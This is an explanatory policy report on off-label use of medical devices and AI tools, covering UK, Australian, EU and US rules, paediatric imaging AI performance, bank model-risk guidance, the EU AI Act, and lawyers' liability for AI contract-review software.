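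In the UK, clinicians who use a device off-label without the manufacturer's approval do so at their own risk. The MHRA warns that they or their employer could face claims from injured patients. If no suitable device exists, the MHRA expects clinicians to document a risk assessment, review it periodically, tell the patient during the consent procedure and note the off-label use in the patient's records.

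Australia also leaves the decision to the clinician, who must obtain informed consent and tell the patient that the use is off-label. The TGA, the country's device regulator, is stricter than the FDA about what companies may tell clinicians. Its *Understanding regulation of off-label use of medical devices* allows a supplier to provide non-promotional information about an off-label use if the treating clinician asks for it. If the supplier sends the same information unprompted, the TGA may treat it as illegal advertising.

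The EU asks more of manufacturers. Team-NB's *Data generated from 'Off-Label' Use of a device* (2022) is a position paper from the association of notified bodies, the organisations that certify medical devices in Europe. It gives the example of using a device on children when the instructions don't cover them, and holds clinicians accountable for such off-label use. But manufacturers must look for systematic off-label use after a device goes on sale. If they find it, they should try to reduce it and consider whether it reveals a real medical need. If it does, they can run a clinical investigation, because data from off-label use usually carry little more weight than individual case reports.

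A clinician can use a language model off-label by typing one sentence. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* gives the example of a tool that helps doctors decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 with suspected lung cancer. If a doctor asks it to rule out a lung abscess, the tool may do so, even though its developer assessed the risks only for cancer.

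### Which decision-support tools escape FDA review

Off-label rules apply only to medical devices, and US law excludes some decision-support software from that category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, gives the agency's non-binding interpretation of the law. To be excluded, software must meet four conditions:

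- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as heart traces and continuous glucose readings.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

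Software that reads scans or advises patients or carers remains a device. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because users lack time to review its reasoning, so a sepsis alert is probably still a device.

The main change in 2026 concerns tools that give a single recommendation, which would normally fail the third condition. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against them if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency illustrates the limits with pairs of similar tools:

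| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still oversees the tool as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis | Also analyses the image |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
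| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for back pain after an injury |

The National Law Review notes that the agency also removed urgency from the third condition, but this makes little difference to emergency tools because urgency still counts under the fourth.

These distinctions depend on what the developer intends. Suppose a doctor uses the chronic back pain tool to ask about a patient who has just fallen off a ladder. The tool is now functioning as a regulated device, but the developer never intended this use, so the FDA would probably have had no reason to review it.

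To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the required inputs, the validation results and any groups on which the tool has not been tested. The output should also show when expected data are missing. This information would make a good scope statement, but no reviewer checks it before sale, and HTI-5 removed the separate documentation requirement for tools in certified record systems.

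### Should clinicians use imaging AI off-label on children?

There is substantial evidence against using adult imaging tools on children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied these tools to children without adapting them. All but two reported worse performance. Tools that found 68 to 100 percent of lung nodules in adults found only 26 to 68 percent in children, and results were generally worst in children aged two or under. The size of the drop is uncertain because many of the studies used small or unusual groups of patients and some used the same data.

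False alarms can increase too. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* describes models that researchers trained on adult chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart. Among healthy children under 11, the younger the child, the more often the models wrongly detected one. Adjusting the X-rays' contrast did not solve the problem. Policywise's *Beyond the label* (2026) cites a thyroid tool for adults that had a specificity of 36 percent in children, which means it wrongly flagged 64 of every 100 harmless nodules.

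Clinicians may not be able to anticipate the errors a tool makes outside its scope. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2024 law journal article, argues that doctors don't know enough about AI to make a fully informed decision about using it off-label. It calls for binding rules instead of guidance.

The best argument for off-label use is that children often have no alternative. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, examined 952 entries in the FDA's list of AI devices. Only 42 (4.4 percent) were specifically labelled for patients under 18, and five were exclusively for children. Whitney and colleagues, writing on the ethics of off-label imaging AI, warn that a complete ban could deprive patients of benefits. They want developers, hospitals, clinicians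 and patients' representatives to share responsibility for making off-label use safe.

A tool that works less well on children can still help a careful radiologist. Suppose she finds 80 of 100 nodules alone, and the tool finds half of those she misses. Together they find 90. But if she searches less carefully because she has the tool, and finds only 60 herself, the total falls back to 80. If the tool finds only 26 percent of what she misses, the benefit disappears when the number she finds herself drops from 80 to 73.

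Off-label use is much easier to defend when the radiologist reads the scan before looking at the tool's marks than when the tool is used for triage, where it influences which scans a doctor reads first. Laborie and colleagues report that in 2022 American radiologists' professional body warned that triage tools made for adults could push important findings in children down the queue. Before either use, a hospital should compare the tool with its own radiologists on past scans of children of different ages.

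Better labels would help, but they could also reduce the number of tools available to children. Doctors and researchers writing in Policywise want manufacturers to state whether a device is for children and whether they tested it on any. They worry that companies will print "not indicated for pediatric use" to avoid the cost of testing, so they also want incentives and easier validation. They lead a consortium that supports developers of children's devices, so they have an interest in such incentives, but their concern is reasonable.

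Even a label that includes children is weak evidence that a device was validated on them. Laborie and colleagues cite a count of 149 AI devices labelled for use in children in 2024. Only 28 had validation data that included children, 22 had data from adults alone, and no information was given for the other 99. A hospital could therefore use most of these devices on a child as labelled without being able to confirm that they were validated for children.

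### Banks and SR 26-2

US bank regulators address the problem more directly, but without binding rules. On 17 April 2026 they replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on the risks of financial models, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states, "Using a model beyond its intended purpose introduces additional uncertainty and risk." A bank that extends a model's use should consider analysing the new use and its limitations further, and review its existing controls.

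Suppose a bank that uses a consumer credit score for personal loans wants to use it for small-business loans too. It could check several hundred past business loans to see whether owners with higher scores defaulted less often. If the score works less well for new firms, the bank could limit the size of their loans or have an officer review them. Even if the company that sells the score keeps its formula secret, the Federal Reserve considers it sound practice for the bank to validate the score and compare its predictions with what happened.

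Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover landlords, so SafeRent's customers could not have relied on it.

*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them.

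A loan-office chatbot built on a language model therefore falls outside SR 26-2, even though it is more likely than a credit score to receive out-of-scope requests. Suppose a bank uses one to explain mortgage products, and a customer enters her income and asks whether she would qualify. If the chatbot replies that the bank would turn her down, she may never apply. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that evaluates someone's details and tells them it would decline has treated the inquiry as an application. The bank could then owe her a rejection notice without knowing it. Regulation B applies regardless of the technology, so the bank should have the chatbot decline such questions and refer customers to a loan officer.

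A bank can also connect the two kinds of tool. If a language model reads applicants' bank statements and passes their income to a scoring model, SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the language model. The bank should still check a sample of the extracted figures, because the guidance on managing a model's risk includes the quality of its inputs.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the provider (the developer) and the deployer. In EMJ's *Ethical AI in Radiology* (2026), Hugh Harvey of Hardian Health highlights that the Act spreads responsibility from development to everyday use. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and many AI medical devices.

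The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so a provider can't limit the purpose in the manual while advertising a broader one. The provider must also assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour, such as a hospital sending children's scans to a tool intended for adults.

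The instructions for a high-risk system must describe its purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could create risks. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override its output. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor the system. A deployer that controls the input data must also make sure the data suit the intended purpose.

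A deployer also becomes the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. If a European lender starts using its product-information chatbot to judge applicants' creditworthiness, the lender takes on the provider's duties, including risk management, testing and documentation. The original developer must help by sharing information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Developers therefore have a good reason to list excluded uses.

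This rule does not cover every change of use. If a hospital uses an imaging tool meant for adults on a child, the rule doesn't apply if the tool was already high-risk. The hospital might become the provider under a separate rule on substantial modifications, but that rule concerns changes to the system, and giving it a child's scan is arguably not one. The hospital would still breach its duty to follow the tool's instructions. It is unclear how this duty fits with medical device law, which leaves room for clinicians to use devices off-label.

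Courts and regulators will have to wait to settle who is responsible, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone systems, including those used for credit assessment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

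### Lawyers and their software contracts

A law firm's contract-review tool is not normally high-risk under the AI Act, so the firm's professional duties matter more. Lawyers are responsible for the work they give to clients and courts, whatever software they use. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by those citations.

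Checking all of an AI tool's output would remove much of the benefit of using it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory, makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has a tool summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all if she has already compared its summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. This is sensible as long as she repeats the comparison for each new type of contract.

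The opinion also suggests that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has good experience with it. This advice is riskier because it could lead the lawyer to trust the tool too much on types of work where they have no such experience.

Software contracts often put most of the financial risk on the customer. Typical terms provide the tool "as is", require the customer to check its output and limit the developer's liability to a year's fees. Suppose a law firm pays £12,000 a year for a contract-review tool, which misses a clause and costs a client £400,000. The client can claim the full loss from the firm if the firm was negligent, but the firm may recover only £12,000 from the developer. US lawyers generally can't pass this risk on to their clients, because the profession's model rules bar them from limiting malpractice liability in advance unless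 the client has independent legal advice.

English courts can strike down a liability limit in a company's standard terms if it is unreasonable, but a commercial customer shouldn't rely on this. A firm with enough bargaining power could ask for a higher liability limit for errors within the written scope and, in return, accept the risk of out-of-scope work, provided the tool flags such work clearly. The developer would then have a financial reason to make its scope claims accurate, but also to define the scope narrowly. A small firm will probably have to accept the standard terms and check that its insurance covers mistakes made with AI.

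### An adult-only tool and a six-year-old patient

Suppose a hospital buys software that marks nodules on chest CT scans and is labelled only for patients aged 18 or over. The hospital's imaging system automatically sends it every chest CT. A six-year-old with bone cancer has a scan to check whether the disease has spread. The software marks nothing, the radiologist overlooks a small nodule, and the child's treatment starts three months late.

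In the US, the developer has probably met its duties under device law if its label was clear and its staff never promoted use on children. Knowing that the hospital sends children's scans would not change this by itself. In the EU, the developer should have anticipated the misuse and taken steps to control it. It should also look for signs that the use is systematic, such as 40 children's scans a month from the same hospital. In either place, the developer could have prevented the problem with an eligibility rule that checks the patient's age or date of birth, which the scan's header normally includes.

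The hospital decided to send the scan, though perhaps without realising it. US law protects a practitioner's authority to use a device on a patient, but here a technician's routing rule applied the tool before any clinician had considered whether it suited this child. In the UK, the MHRA's advice would call for a documented risk assessment, and the hospital could be liable as the radiologist's employer. *Artificial intelligence implementation in pediatric radiology* (2026), a joint statement by several professional societies, addresses how buyers should choose, introduce and monitor such tools for children, and proposes child-specific safety ratings.

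The radiologist is responsible for her own reading of the scan. A court would ask whether a reasonably careful radiologist would have found the nodule, and "the software marked nothing" would be a weak defence. But she may not have known that the tool was for adults only. If she didn't know, she had no reason to discount its result, and she could not have told the parents that the use was off-label, which British and Australian guidance would expect her to do.

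If the label doesn't mention age, using the tool on a child may not be off-label. Zapotoczny and colleagues found no mention of age for 59.6 percent of the AI devices whose indications they could examine, and they point out that US device labelling rules contain no instructions on age. In such a case, the developer has made no false statement about children, the hospital has followed the label, and the radiologist has no off-label use to disclose. The rules on off-label use then don't help, though the child is in just as much danger.

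A tool that only turns the radiologist's notes into a summary and a proposed diagnosis, without analysing the scan, may escape FDA review in practice. It could still suggest a diagnosis that is common in adults but rare in children, and the hospital might have no FDA-reviewed label to consult.

Making the radiologist the main safeguard is unlikely to work. Suppose the hospital scans 60 children a year and she remembers the age limit 95 percent of the time. The chance that she forgets at least once during the year is

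1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95

or 95 percent. One age rule in the software could stop all 60 scans, as long as the recorded ages are correct.

The hospital can close much of this gap in its purchase contract, whatever the label says. The contract can require the developer to state which ages it tested, block scans of patients of other ages by default, and report the number of blocked scans each month. The hospital can name a senior radiologist who may lift the block for an age group after a test on the hospital's own scans. Until the block is lifted, the screen should show that the tool has not analysed the scan.
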